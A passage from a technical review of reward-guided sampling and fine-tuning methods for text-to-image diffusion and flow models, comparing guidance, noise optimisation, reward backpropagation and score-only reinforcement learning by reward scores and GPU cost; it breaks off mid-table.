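Gradient-free search can also test noise candidates within a single chain. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) proposes a method that tries several noise arrays at each step, scores the x̂₀ that each produces, and searches further around the best array. The method works with any reward, but it has no weights to correct the bias of x̂₀.

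| Method | What it scores during sampling | Uses the reward's gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal guidance | One-step estimate | Yes |
| Loss-guided diffusion | Several samples around that estimate | Yes |
| Steepest Guidance | Samples of possible clean images | No |
| Backpropagation through the remaining steps | Finished image | Yes |
| Feynman–Kac steering | Usually the one-step estimate, in several chains | No |
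| DAS | One-step estimate, in several chains | Yes, to move the chains |
| ψ-Sampler | One-step estimate | Yes, to choose the starting noise |
| Noise trajectory search | One-step estimate, for several noise candidates | No |

Gradients and selection solve different problems. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a generator whose outputs form two separate clusters, with a reward that is constant within each cluster but higher in one. The gradient is zero, so guidance leaves the chance of landing in the better cluster at one half, while best-of-n raises it to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. They found a similar pattern with FLUX.1-dev when they prompted it for a neon sign with particular words. Guidance exploited the reward without producing the right text, but selecting among several guided images helped substantially.

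Goyal and colleagues tested guidance combined with candidate selection on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward and 51 animal prompts. Universal guidance alone raised the score to 1.26 times its unguided value. Selecting among 40 candidates during sampling raised it to 1.19 times that value and took 180 times as long as unguided generation. Combining guidance with selection among four candidates raised it to 1.61 times and took 41 times as long. The combined method's images differed more from the generator's usual images than those from selection alone, but less than those from universal guidance.

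### One generation or many

Guidance with the one-step estimate runs the sampling chain once, while noise optimisation runs it dozens of times. Guidance also needs to hold the intermediate results of only one step in memory. But it uses the score of an estimated image that the chain may never produce, and it doesn't score the finished image. Noise optimisation scores the finished image on every pass and can return the best one.

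Noise optimisation leaves the sampler unchanged, so every result is an image that the generator could have made from some noise. Guidance loses this safeguard because it changes the latent between network passes. Bansal and colleagues warn that strong guidance can push the latent away from realistic images faster than the network can correct it.

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives some idea of how much reward the one-step shortcut loses. One of its baselines, DATE, uses a one-step estimate to adjust the prompt embedding during sampling. With HPSv2 as the reward, DATE raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 23.5 to 29.2, while DNO, which uses full backpropagation, reached 33.7. DATE took about as long as DTO and far less time than DNO. Best-of-10 reached only 27.5 on HPSv2 but scored higher than DATE on ImageReward, 0.57 to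 0.34. On a second set of prompts, best-of-10 beat DATE on both scores. Because DATE changes the prompt embedding rather than the latent, these results are only indirect evidence about guidance.

### Strength, timing and signs of failure

The derivation above gives a strength of s_t = √(1 − α_t)/λ, but the right λ depends on the scale and steepness of the reward, so users have to tune the strength for each reward. Bansal and colleagues multiplied √(1 − α_t) by 6 for matching a style, 100 for object detection and 20,000 for face recognition. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the error from the one-step estimate grows at least in proportion to the strength, so a high setting can't simply make up for a poor gradient.

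The reward gradient is least accurate in the early denoising steps, which determine the image's composition. It is more accurate in later steps, but by then it can change only details. When Kim guided a single step of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the one-step estimate raised HPSv2 less than half as much at high noise as at low noise.

Dandapanthula and Boffi derive a schedule that weakens guidance while the outcome is uncertain. They replace the constant strength 1/λ with 1/(λ + 2v_t), where v_t is the variance of the clean image given x_t. At λ = 1, the strength rises from one third to 1 as v_t falls from 1 to 0. The formula is exact for a Gaussian generator with equal variance in every direction and a quadratic reward. For images, v_t is unknown, so the generator's assumed variance becomes a setting to tune. The schedule takes no extra computation.

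Their pictures from FLUX.1-dev show typical failures of guidance at constant strength. A reward for blueness produced a flat blue image without the artist from the prompt. A reward for brightness in one corner removed a welder who was in the way. With ImageReward, one image lacked the brush an archaeologist was supposed to hold, and in another the scene was not split in two as instructed. The weaker early guidance restored the missing content in these examples, but they come without a count of how often it does so.

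### A test of looking ahead

Kim's method, VaLoP, is designed to give a better gradient at high noise. It takes one large deterministic step from x_t to a latent with 60% of the current noise level, scores that latent with StitchVM's value model, and backpropagates through the step to x_t. The value model is more accurate at the lower noise level, and the step is shorter than a jump to the finished image. A faster version uses a small network trained to predict the part of the gradient that passes through the generator.

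Kim tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large and FLUX.1-dev on 200 prompts, with three random seeds per prompt and images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Kim guided each generator towards one score at a time (HPSv2, the LAION aesthetic score or CLIP similarity) and used the other scores and GenEval, which has its own prompts, as checks. The table gives the results for the Medium model with HPSv2 as the reward, and the time and memory per image on an H100 graphics card.

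| Guidance | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 0.99 | 0.69 | – | – |
| One-step estimate | 36.1 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 54.5 s | 44 GB |
| StitchVM | 36.6 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 17.8 s | 19 GB |
| VaLoP | 38.2 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 30.4 s | 25 GB |
| VaLoP, faster version | 38.7 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 15.4 s | 19 GB |

StitchVM raised ImageReward but lowered GenEval, so a gain on a second preference model doesn't guarantee that an image has the right objects. VaLoP raised the target reward more than StitchVM or the one-step estimate did for all three generators and all three rewards. The gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where the one-step estimate raised HPSv2 from 29.8 to 32.0 and VaLoP raised it to 32.8. All the measures are automatic, and the image tests don't include best-of-n or noise optimisation.

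A better gradient didn't prevent over-optimisation of a weak reward. With CLIP similarity as the reward for the Medium model, the one-step estimate raised that score from 28.8 to 34.3 but lowered HPSv2 from 28.6 to 25.4 and ImageReward from 0.99 to 0.62. VaLoP raised CLIP similarity further, to 36.0, and did less damage, but HPSv2 still fell to 26.6.

Kim also tested the method with parts removed, using the Medium model and HPSv2. The score was 35.8 without the lookahead, 36.5 with the lookahead but no backpropagation through the generator, and 38.2 with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from backpropagating through the generator, which computes how a change to the current latent would alter the later one.

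## Training with the same gradient: the weights or the noise

Noise optimisation and gradient guidance start afresh for each image. Reward backpropagation fine-tuning uses the same gradient to change the generator's weights, so its effects carry over to later images.

### One backward pass, two kinds of update

Write a deterministic denoising step as x_{t−1} = f_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights, and let g_t be the gradient of the score with respect to x_t. The backward pass starts from g_0, the gradient at the finished latent, and repeats

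g_t = (∂f_θ/∂x_t)ᵀ · g_{t−1}

until it reaches g_T, the gradient with respect to the initial noise z. Along the way, each step also contributes a term to the gradient for the weights:

∇_θ r = Σ_t (∂f_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ)ᵀ · g_{t−1}

Noise optimisation adds a multiple of g_T to z, which improves one image. Fine-tuning averages ∇_θ r over many prompts and noise arrays, which raises the expected reward of all images.

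Fine-tuning can stop the backward pass after the K steps nearest the image, because its gradient is a sum over steps and K of the terms have been computed by then. All the steps share the same weights, so an update from even one term changes how the network behaves throughout sampling. A search over the initial noise needs the backward pass to run through the whole chain, because g_T is the last quantity it computes.

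### ReFL, DRaFT and the last step

ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), which Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward in 2023, uses a single term. It runs the sampler without gradients up to a random step, late enough for the predicted clean image x̂₀ to get a meaningful score. It then backpropagates that score through only that prediction.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) scored the finished image instead. Its method, DRaFT, originally backpropagated through all 50 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To save memory, it combined gradient checkpointing with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small addition, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. AlignProp (Prabhudesai and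 colleagues, 2023) also uses checkpointing and LoRA, and randomly varies the number of steps the gradient passes through.

DRaFT trained faster and reached higher final scores when Clark and colleagues backpropagated through fewer sampling steps. They compared K = 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 steps with HPSv2 as the reward, and K = 1 gave the most improvement for the computation used. They attribute this pattern to the gradient exploding as it passes through more steps. Clipping the gradient's norm helped but didn't close the gap, as one would expect if the long chain also distorts the gradient's direction.

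To test whether training on the last step can change only fine detail, Clark and colleagues used the fine-tuned weights for only the last few sampling steps and the original weights before that. They also tried the reverse. The fine-tuned weights mattered early in sampling as well as late, so what the network learned from almost noise-free latents carried over to much noisier ones.

With K = 1, nearly all the computation goes into generating the image, since 50 network passes yield one gradient. A variant called DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") gets extra gradients from each image. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished latent, removes it with one network pass, scores the result, and repeats this n times. Summing the n extra gradients reduces the random error. With n = 2, training took about 10% more computation per update but was about twice as efficient as plain K = 1 and roughly twice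 as fast as ReFL.

Clark and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score. This model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model followed it less than half the time. Users can weaken the effect of such training afterwards by multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1, and blend two rewards by adding the LoRA weights from separate training runs.

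### What DDPO puts in place of the gradient

DDPO, a 2023 method by Black and colleagues, uses only reward values. Its sampler is stochastic, so each step becomes x_{t−1} = f_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · ε_t, where ε_t is the fresh noise. The score-function gradient for one image is then

r · Σ_t (∂f_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ)ᵀ · ε_t/σ_t

This has the same form as the pathwise gradient, with r · ε_t/σ_t in place of g_{t−1}. DDPO makes the noise that the sampler added more likely if the image scored well. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, since hardly any of ε_t points towards a higher reward.

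Clark and colleagues compared DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, with training on the reward's gradient. They used the LAION aesthetic score as the reward and the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach a score of 7.4. Training with the gradient was more than 200 times as fast, but it eventually produced images that were nearly identical to one another. Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information whenever a reward gradient is available.

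### Why much recent training uses only scores

Despite that result, much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 uses score-function gradients. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) is the best-known example. It generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses this normalized reward in place of r in the formula above.

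*Flow-GRPO* gets the randomness it needs by converting the flow-matching model's ODE sampler into an SDE sampler. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the ODE and creates variation by slightly changing the initial noise.

**Rewards without gradients.** The most convincing reason to use these methods is that many useful rewards aren't differentiable. Flow-GRPO, for example, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's own checks as the reward, which return pass or fail and so have no gradient. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a GenEval score of 0.95 for the model after 5,600 steps of Flow-GRPO, and 0.97 after 3,800 steps of a successor, TempFlow-GRPO. The unmodified model scored 0.69 in Kim's tests.

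People's choices have no gradient either. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on one person's choices, without a reward model. One of the researchers made these choices by comparing 3,200 pairs of images over about four hours.

Supporters of direct gradients reply that a differentiable substitute often exists. Clark and colleagues replaced JPEG file size with the difference between an image and its compressed copy, and wrote the compression as differentiable operations. To add strawberries to a bowl of fruit, they used an object detector's confidence as the reward. Confidence is smooth but only a rough substitute for a requirement such as "exactly four strawberries".

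In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) favour direct gradients but acknowledge that long sampling chains use a lot of memory and make the product of Jacobians unstable, as in noise optimisation.

An experiment by McAllister and colleagues shows how much the long product can slow training. Their method generates two images from the same z with slightly different added noise, and multiplies the difference between the images by the difference between their scores. The result points from the worse image to the better one, as in the Hybrid-2 method for noise optimisation. Training then shifts the network's output in that direction at every sampling step. On the same hardware, the method reached a given reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 40 sampling steps, and 5 times as fast when both used 10.

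They then replaced parts of the method with exact gradients and measured how well the images matched their prompts on OneIG-Bench, a benchmark that was not part of the reward. The best scores during training were:

| Source of the update | Best score |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 79.6 |
| Difference between two scored images, applied at every step | 84.3 |
| Reward model's true gradient, applied at every step | 83.7 |
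| True gradient, backpropagated through the sampling steps | 68.8 |

The reward's gradient did about as well as the estimate. Performance collapsed only when McAllister and colleagues backpropagated the gradient through the whole sampling chain. They didn't try backpropagating through only part of the chain, which Clark and colleagues had already found to work better.

Reward hacking is another argument against backpropagation, which can steer training towards a reward model's errors. But Flow-GRPO, which uses only the reward model's scores, also produced grid-like artefacts in McAllister and colleagues' longer runs, so avoiding backpropagation doesn't prevent reward hacking.

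### Shorter paths for the gradient

Wang and colleagues address the memory and stability problems by separating generation from the backward pass. A flow-matching sampler computes x_{i−1} = x_i − h_i · v_i, where v_i is the network's predicted velocity at step i and h_i the step size. The finished latent is therefore the initial noise minus the sum of all the terms h_i · v_i. Their simplest variant, FlowBP-Sparse, generates the image without gradients and then reruns the network at a few randomly chosen steps, treating the inputs as constants. The gradient becomes

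∇_θ r = −Σ_{chosen i} h_i · (∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ)ᵀ · g_0

Every chosen step uses g_0, the gradient at the finished latent, so the method doesn't multiply Jacobians and its memory use depends only on the number of chosen steps. The formula leaves out how a change at one step alters the latents at later steps. DTO makes a similar approximation when it optimises a single image.

FlowBP-Sparse is nearly the same as the algorithm in the third row of the table above, in which McAllister and colleagues applied the true gradient at every step. The two research groups started from opposite approaches and arrived at similar updates, which differ mainly in whether the direction comes from the reward model's gradient or from a comparison of scored images.

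FlowBP-Bridge adds back a single Jacobian, so some of the gradient from later steps reaches earlier ones. FlowBP-Lagrange divides the sampling run into two long jumps and approximates each from several velocities. It builds on LeapAlign, an earlier 2026 method that uses one velocity per jump. Wang and colleagues trained each generator with HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, as the reward for 250 to 300 updates, using 64 images per update. The table shows HPSv2.1 scores multiplied by 100.

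| Training method | HPSv2.1, SD 3.5 Medium | ImageReward, SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| ReFL | 38.7 | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT-LV | 38.2 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| LeapAlign | 39.2 | 1.44 | 0.67 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 39.4 | 1.43 | 0.68 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 39.7 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 40.0 | 1.45 | 0.70 |

ReFL, the oldest method, achieves almost nine tenths of the best gain in HPSv2.1, so using the gradient at all matters more than the refinements. Direct gradients also raised GenEval scores without training on GenEval, though only by a few points. The comparison doesn't include Flow-GRPO or any other score-based method. Since McAllister and colleagues left out truncated backpropagation, neither paper compares the best versions of the two approaches.

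### Adjoint matching

The methods so far only increase the reward. *Adjoint Matching* (2024), by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, trains the model toward the tilted distribution, which limits how far the model should move. It treats fine-tuning as a control problem, in which a learned correction u steers a stochastic sampler at every step. The objective is the reward minus ½‖u‖² summed over the sampling run, and this penalty equals the KL divergence between the steered and the original sampling paths.

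At the optimum, the correction u is proportional to the gradient of the objective with respect to the current latent. Up to its sign, this gradient is the adjoint from control theory. Computing it exactly requires backpropagating through the steered sampler, including u. Adjoint matching instead backpropagates the reward's gradient through the original sampler only. It then trains the network with a squared-error loss to output the corresponding correction at each step, so weight updates don't require backpropagating through the whole chain.

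*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that this "lean" adjoint differs from the true pathwise gradient because it leaves out two terms that depend on u. These terms cancel when u is optimal, so omitting them doesn't change the optimal solution.

Whether training reaches the tilted distribution also depends on how much noise the sampler adds. Training changes the denoising steps but not the distribution of the initial noise z. If z largely determined the image, training could not make the values of z that lead to low-reward images rarer, and the model's output would differ from the tilted distribution. Adjoint matching therefore uses a "memoryless" schedule, which adds so much noise during sampling that the final image no longer depends on z.

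A one-step generator can't use this remedy because it has no intermediate steps at which to add noise. It can still reach the tilted distribution if the distribution of z changes.

### HyperNoise: tilting the noise

In *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), Eyring, Karthik and colleagues freeze the generator and train a second network to correct the initial noise. Their method, HyperNoise, is an amortised version of ReNO, which several of them had developed earlier.

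Let p₀ be the Gaussian density of z and p the distribution of the generator's images. The tilted distribution of images is p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The matching noise distribution is

p₀*(z) = p₀(z) · exp(r(G(z))/λ)/Z

To verify this, take any set A of images. If z follows p₀*, the probability that the generated image belongs to A is

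∫_{G(z) in A} p₀(z) · exp(r(G(z))/λ)/Z dz = ∫_A p(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)/Z dx

The two sides are equal because the weight depends on z only through the image, and noise drawn from p₀ produces images distributed as p. The right-hand side is the probability of A under p*. So if z is drawn from p₀*, the frozen generator produces exactly the tilted distribution.

HyperNoise approximates p₀* with a network f that replaces z with z + f(z). The network also receives the prompt, which the notation omits. With λ = 1, training minimises the KL divergence of the corrected noise from p₀, minus the expected reward. The reward gradient flows back to the corrected noise, as in ReNO, and then to the weights of f.

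### The KL divergence of a learned correction

Penalising the KL divergence of a one-step generator's images directly would require their probability densities, which are impractical to compute. The divergence of the noise is easier because p₀ is Gaussian. Let q be the density of the corrected noise and J_f the Jacobian of f. If the correction is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives

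q(z + f(z)) = p₀(z)/|det(I + J_f(z))|

where the determinant measures how much the correction stretches a small region around z. The Gaussian densities contribute

ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(z + f(z)) = z · f(z) + ½‖f(z)‖²

Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts for Gaussians, states that the average of z · f(z) equals the average of tr J_f(z), the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. Putting these together,

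KL(q‖p₀) = E[½‖f(z)‖² + tr J_f(z) − ln|det(I + J_f(z))|]

If f shifts every z by the same vector of length δ, then J_f is zero and the KL divergence is δ²/2, as in the earlier example with a linear reward. HyperNoise keeps only this first term in general:

KL(q‖p₀) ≈ ½ · E‖f(z)‖²

Eyring and colleagues bound the error for a correction f that varies slowly. If f(z) and f(z′) never differ by more than L times the distance between z and z′, with L below 1, the error in d dimensions is at most d · (−ln(1 − L) − L), or about dL²/2 for small L.

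This bound can be large because d is large. With 16,384 dimensions, it is 0.8 nats at L = 0.01 but 88 nats at L = 0.1. A correction that shrinks every noise array by 10% reaches the 88-nat bound, since the approximation gives 82 nats and the true KL divergence is 170. Eyring and colleagues don't enforce a limit on L. They set f to zero at the start of training and rely on the penalty to keep it small.

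A limit on the noise also limits the images. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same function can never increase the KL divergence between them, so

KL(corrected images‖original images) ≤ KL(q‖p₀)

For the exact tilted noise, the two sides are equal. In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurately the right-hand side is estimated, and the estimate ½ · E‖f(z)‖² can be too low.

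### HyperNoise against search and direct fine-tuning

The correcting network is a copy of the generator with LoRA weights, so the generator's own weights need to be in memory only once. It adds one network pass per image. Eyring and colleagues trained it on about 70,000 prompts with the same four-reward sum as ReNO, then tested it on GenEval. In that test, best-of-n used 50 images and ReNO used 50 iterations.

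| Generator | Unmodified | HyperNoise | Best-of-50 | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, 4 steps | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | – | 0.76 (40 s) |

HyperNoise achieved 45% to 57% of ReNO's improvement with almost no delay. It scored below best-of-50 on both generators where Eyring and colleagues compared the two methods. The correction also transferred to other sampling schedules. Trained with one-step generation, it raised SANA-Sprint's four-step score from 0.73 to 0.77, but improved the 32-step score by only 0.01.

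Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint directly with the same rewards lowered its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67, and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four steps. Eyring and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and conclude that correcting the noise works better. But the comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because that baseline had no penalty for moving away from the original model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every direct-gradient method raised GenEval, although their generator used many steps.

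A simpler experiment rewarded redness, measured as the red channel minus the average of green and blue. Direct fine-tuning moved the model away from realistic images, and at the usual learning rate it soon produced nothing but red. HyperNoise also made the images redder but largely preserved their ImageReward scores, a measure of how well they matched the prompt.

HyperNoise made SANA-Sprint's images slightly less varied, raising the average DINO similarity between images for the same prompt from 0.78 to 0.83. ReNO had lowered this similarity for SD-Turbo. The difference may come from the generators, but HyperNoise's single network has to handle every prompt and every z, so it could also be learning corrections that favour a common style.

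### LeNO: learning the correction from scores

LeNO, the method from *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, trains the same kind of correction without reward gradients. Its network predicts an average correction μ(z) for each noise array and prompt. One training update works as follows:

1. Draw z and a prompt, and compute μ(z).
2. Create 32 random corrections a_i = η · μ(z) + σ · ε_i, where ε_i is Gaussian noise, η = 0.3 and σ = 0.2.
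3. Add each a_i to z, rescale the result to the original length of z, generate the image and score it.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Change the network so that corrections with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

This is GRPO applied to the noise instead of the denoising steps, so it works with a deterministic one-step generator. The random corrections act like the perturbations in gradient-free search. Before the rescaling, the reward part of the first update moves μ(z) along the score-weighted sum of the ε_i, a noisy estimate of the reward's gradient.

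LeNO also provides a firmer limit on the KL divergence. If μ is zero, the random corrections and the rescaling leave the distribution of z exactly Gaussian, because they keep its length and favour no direction. A nonzero μ only shifts the mean of the correction a. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with variance σ² whose means differ by η · μ(z) is η²‖μ(z)‖²/(2σ²). By the data-processing inequality, turning z and a into the corrected noise can't increase it, so

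KL(q‖p₀) ≤ η²/(2σ²) · E‖μ(z)‖²

Unlike HyperNoise's approximation, this is a true upper bound, and it doesn't require the correction to be invertible or to vary slowly. But it can be very loose. With σ = 0.2, its penalty on an average correction of a given length is 25 times that of HyperNoise's formula. Perhaps for that reason, the penalty works best with a small weight. When ImageReward was the target, a weight of 0.01 gave a gain of 0.25, and a weight of 1 gave 0.01. Removing the penalty gave 0.19, but the margins of error overlap.

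The correction has to depend on z as well as on the prompt. In the LeNO experiments, when the network received a fixed dummy array instead of the actual noise, the reward rose briefly and then levelled off. So, unlike in the earlier example with a linear reward, one shift can't suit every starting point.

LeNO's results suggest that gradients matter less in training than in search. As calculated earlier, an estimate from 32 perturbations barely points along the true gradient, and a search for one image relies on only a few such estimates. Training can average the errors over at least 2.5 million scored images, because one network learns from all of them. On GenEval, LeNO scored within 0.01 of HyperNoise. LeNO also did better when PickScore was the only reward, but HyperNoise barely improved on the unmodified generator in that test, so HyperNoise's settings may have been unsuitable.

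Using only scores also makes it possible to use rewards that no gradient can pass through. The LeNO paper applies the method to a generator of protein structures, where scoring a structure means designing amino-acid sequences for it and predicting how they fold. One learned correction raised the share of structures that passed this test from 15% to 31% for the smaller of two generators.

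## Comparing search and training at equal cost

The methods in the last three sections take anywhere from a fraction of a second per image to days of training. Papers usually compare them at an equal number of images or function evaluations, which can hide large differences in compute.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

GPU time is a better unit than function evaluations, which don't count the backward pass that gradient methods also run. In Eyring and colleagues' timings of SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, 50 iterations of ReNO took 20 seconds and best-of-50 took 10, so a gradient iteration took about twice as long as generating and scoring an image. The ratio was the same for SANA-Sprint, another one-step generator, at 30 seconds to 15.

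Longer chains take more computation because checkpointing repeats the forward pass. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that a gradient iteration through a full sampling chain takes three times as much computation as generating an image. In one caption, they count the backward pass alone as three forward passes, which would make the total four. A comparison "at 800 evaluations" can therefore give a gradient method two to four times as much computation as the other methods.

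Two methods can use the same GPU time but take different amounts of time to finish. Best-of-n can generate all its candidates at once on many GPUs, while gradient search has to finish each iteration before starting the next. A fair comparison needs the same generator for every method, a quality measure that none of them optimised, and a stated memory limit. It also needs a stated number of images, because the GPU time used for training is spread over every image made afterwards.

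### Minutes of search against hours of training

No published comparison meets all these conditions. In the most direct one, from 2024, Tang and colleagues compared their noise optimisation method, DNO, with best-of-n and three training methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They reported GPU time on a single type of card, the A800, though the training times are estimates.

| Method | Training time | Time per image | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
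|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 s | 5.37 | 27.8 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-n | – | 10 min | 6.53 | 29.8 | 22.09 |
| DNO | – | 1 min | 5.75 | 28.5 | 21.25 |
| DNO | – | 3 min | 7.20 | 30.3 | 23.17 |
| DNO | – | 5 min | 8.59 | 32.4 | 25.13 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 20 h | 2 s | 6.25 | 27.6 | 22.00 |
| DDPO | 56 h | 2 s | 7.18 | 28.7 | – |
| AlignProp | 12 h | 2 s | 8.94 | 33.0 | – |

The 2-second figure for trained models assumes they run as fast as the original. SPIN-Diffusion learns from a fixed set of preference data and doesn't optimise any of these scores, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

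Using the reward's gradient mattered more than the choice between search and training. DNO and AlignProp, which both backpropagate the reward, achieved the two highest aesthetic scores. DDPO trained for more than four times as long as AlignProp but scored lower than DNO did after five minutes.

At 2 seconds per image, best-of-n can generate about 300 candidates in ten minutes. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normal, the best of 300 is about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, so best-of-n's gain of 1.16 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. DNO's five-minute gain of 3.22 points is then about 8 standard deviations, and best-of-n would need around 10¹⁵ images to match it.

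With 50 sampling steps, best-of-n probably does better than DNO when time is short. By the same calculation, it could try 30 candidates in one minute and reach a score of about 6.2, against 5.75 for DNO. DNO's disadvantage comes from the long sampling chain. With 20 steps, DNO reached 6.77 in one minute, while best-of-n could try 75 candidates and would reach about 6.3.

### When training becomes cheaper

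Suppose training takes T minutes of GPU time, search takes s minutes per image, and the trained model takes a minutes per image. Training then uses less time in total once the number of images exceeds

N = T/(s − a)

AlignProp takes 720 minutes to train (T) and five-minute DNO takes 5 minutes to search for each image (s), so the two take equal time at about 144 images. The 2 seconds the trained model needs per image barely change this result. A user who wants 50 images needs just over 4 hours of search or 12 hours of training. For 1,000 images, search takes 83 hours and training takes less than 13, including generation.

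DDPO scores 7.18, close to what DNO reaches in three minutes per image, so DDPO's 56 hours of training break even with DNO at about 1,120 images. AlignProp has no meaningful break-even point with best-of-n, because best-of-n can't reach AlignProp's score in any practical amount of time.

A faster search or more training time raises the break-even point. If a 20-second search like ReNO were good enough, 12 hours of GPU time would be enough for 2,160 images. Tuning the training settings over three runs would triple T. Backpropagating through only the last sampling step, as in the most efficient version of DRaFT, may take less time than AlignProp did, which would lower the break-even point.

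GPU time also doesn't show who has the hardware to run each method. Tang and colleagues ran DNO on one GPU using under 15 GB of memory, but they say fine-tuning usually requires four to eight data-centre GPUs.

The table's main weakness is that each method is judged by the score it was optimising. In the DNO experiments, the aesthetic score rose by more than three points, but Tang and colleagues report at best that regularisation kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling. The break-even point of 144 images therefore applies to reaching a given aesthetic score, which may not make the picture better.

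### A test in which the gradient helped little

Ma and colleagues got a different result when they compared gradient search with gradient-free search on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Their generator made 256 × 256 images of a given class, and the reward was a DINO-based classifier's confidence that the image showed that class.

The gradient-free method, zero-order search, generated images from a few noise arrays near the current one, moved to the one that gave the best image, and repeated. The gradient method backpropagated the reward through the whole sampling chain, took a plain gradient step on the noise, and rescaled it to its usual length. Ma and colleagues chose the gradient method's learning rate so that both methods took steps of roughly the same size, and they counted the backward passes as computation.

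Gradient search improved faster at first, but its lead didn't become significant as the budget increased. It also used more memory. Ma and colleagues still expect gradients to help with more detailed objectives, such as image editing or filling in a missing region.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict:

- **The baseline.** Tang and colleagues compared DNO with best-of-n. Zero-order search builds on its earlier progress, so it is a stronger opponent for large improvements.
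- **The reward.** A classifier's confidence leaves little to gain once an image clearly shows the right class. The aesthetic score kept rising for as long as Tang and colleagues optimised it.
- **The measure.** Ma and colleagues judge their ImageNet results by FID and the Inception Score, which rate a whole set of images. A method can raise the classifier's confidence further without improving either of them.
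- **The step size.** DNO used Adam. Plain gradient steps with a fixed learning rate make poorer use of the same gradient.
- **The length of the chain.** Ma and colleagues changed only the initial noise, so every gradient had to pass through the entire chain. DNO also changed the noise added at later steps, which has a shorter path to the image.

Tang and colleagues tested the last factor separately, and DNO improved faster when it changed all the noise instead of only the initial noise. The relative importance of the other factors is unknown. Another explanation is that only a small part of the noise has much influence on the image, which would make the wasted movement of a random search less harmful.

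### Searching only the coarse pattern of the noise

In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) added changes of equal size to the initial noise at different spatial frequencies. Low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image, altered its structure, while high-frequency changes had hardly any visible effect.

Their explanation starts from the fact that images contain much more energy at low frequencies, while the initial noise has equal energy at all of them. During sampling, a change at a given frequency shrinks along with the noise until the image's own signal at that frequency becomes stronger than the noise. Coarse patterns reach this point first, so changes to them shrink the least. With some simplifying assumptions, the final effect of a change at frequency ω is proportional to

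ω^(−β/2)

where β describes how quickly the energy of the latents falls with frequency. Ye and colleagues measured β ≈ 1.29 for SDXL, so a change at ten times the frequency has about 23% of the effect.

The search method, SES, uses a wavelet transform to separate the noise into a coarse pattern and finer detail. It keeps the detail fixed and searches over the coarse pattern, which contains 1/256 of the numbers in the full noise. For a 1024 × 1024 image from SDXL, that is 256 numbers instead of 65,536. SES draws ten patterns from a Gaussian distribution, generates and scores the resulting images, shifts the distribution towards the five best patterns found so far, and repeats.

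Random perturbations are far more informative in the smaller space. The earlier formula, √(K/(K + d)), gives a cosine of 0.02 between the true gradient and an estimate from K = 32 perturbations in d = 65,536 dimensions. With d = 256, the estimate's cosine with the coarse part of the gradient is 0.33.

Ye and colleagues gave each search 200 scored images and optimised one reward at a time:

| Search method | Aesthetic, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL | Aesthetic, FLUX.1-dev | ImageReward, FLUX.1-dev |
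|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.22 | −0.14 | 6.19 | 1.02 |
| Zero-order search | 6.21 | 1.31 | 6.57 | 1.54 |
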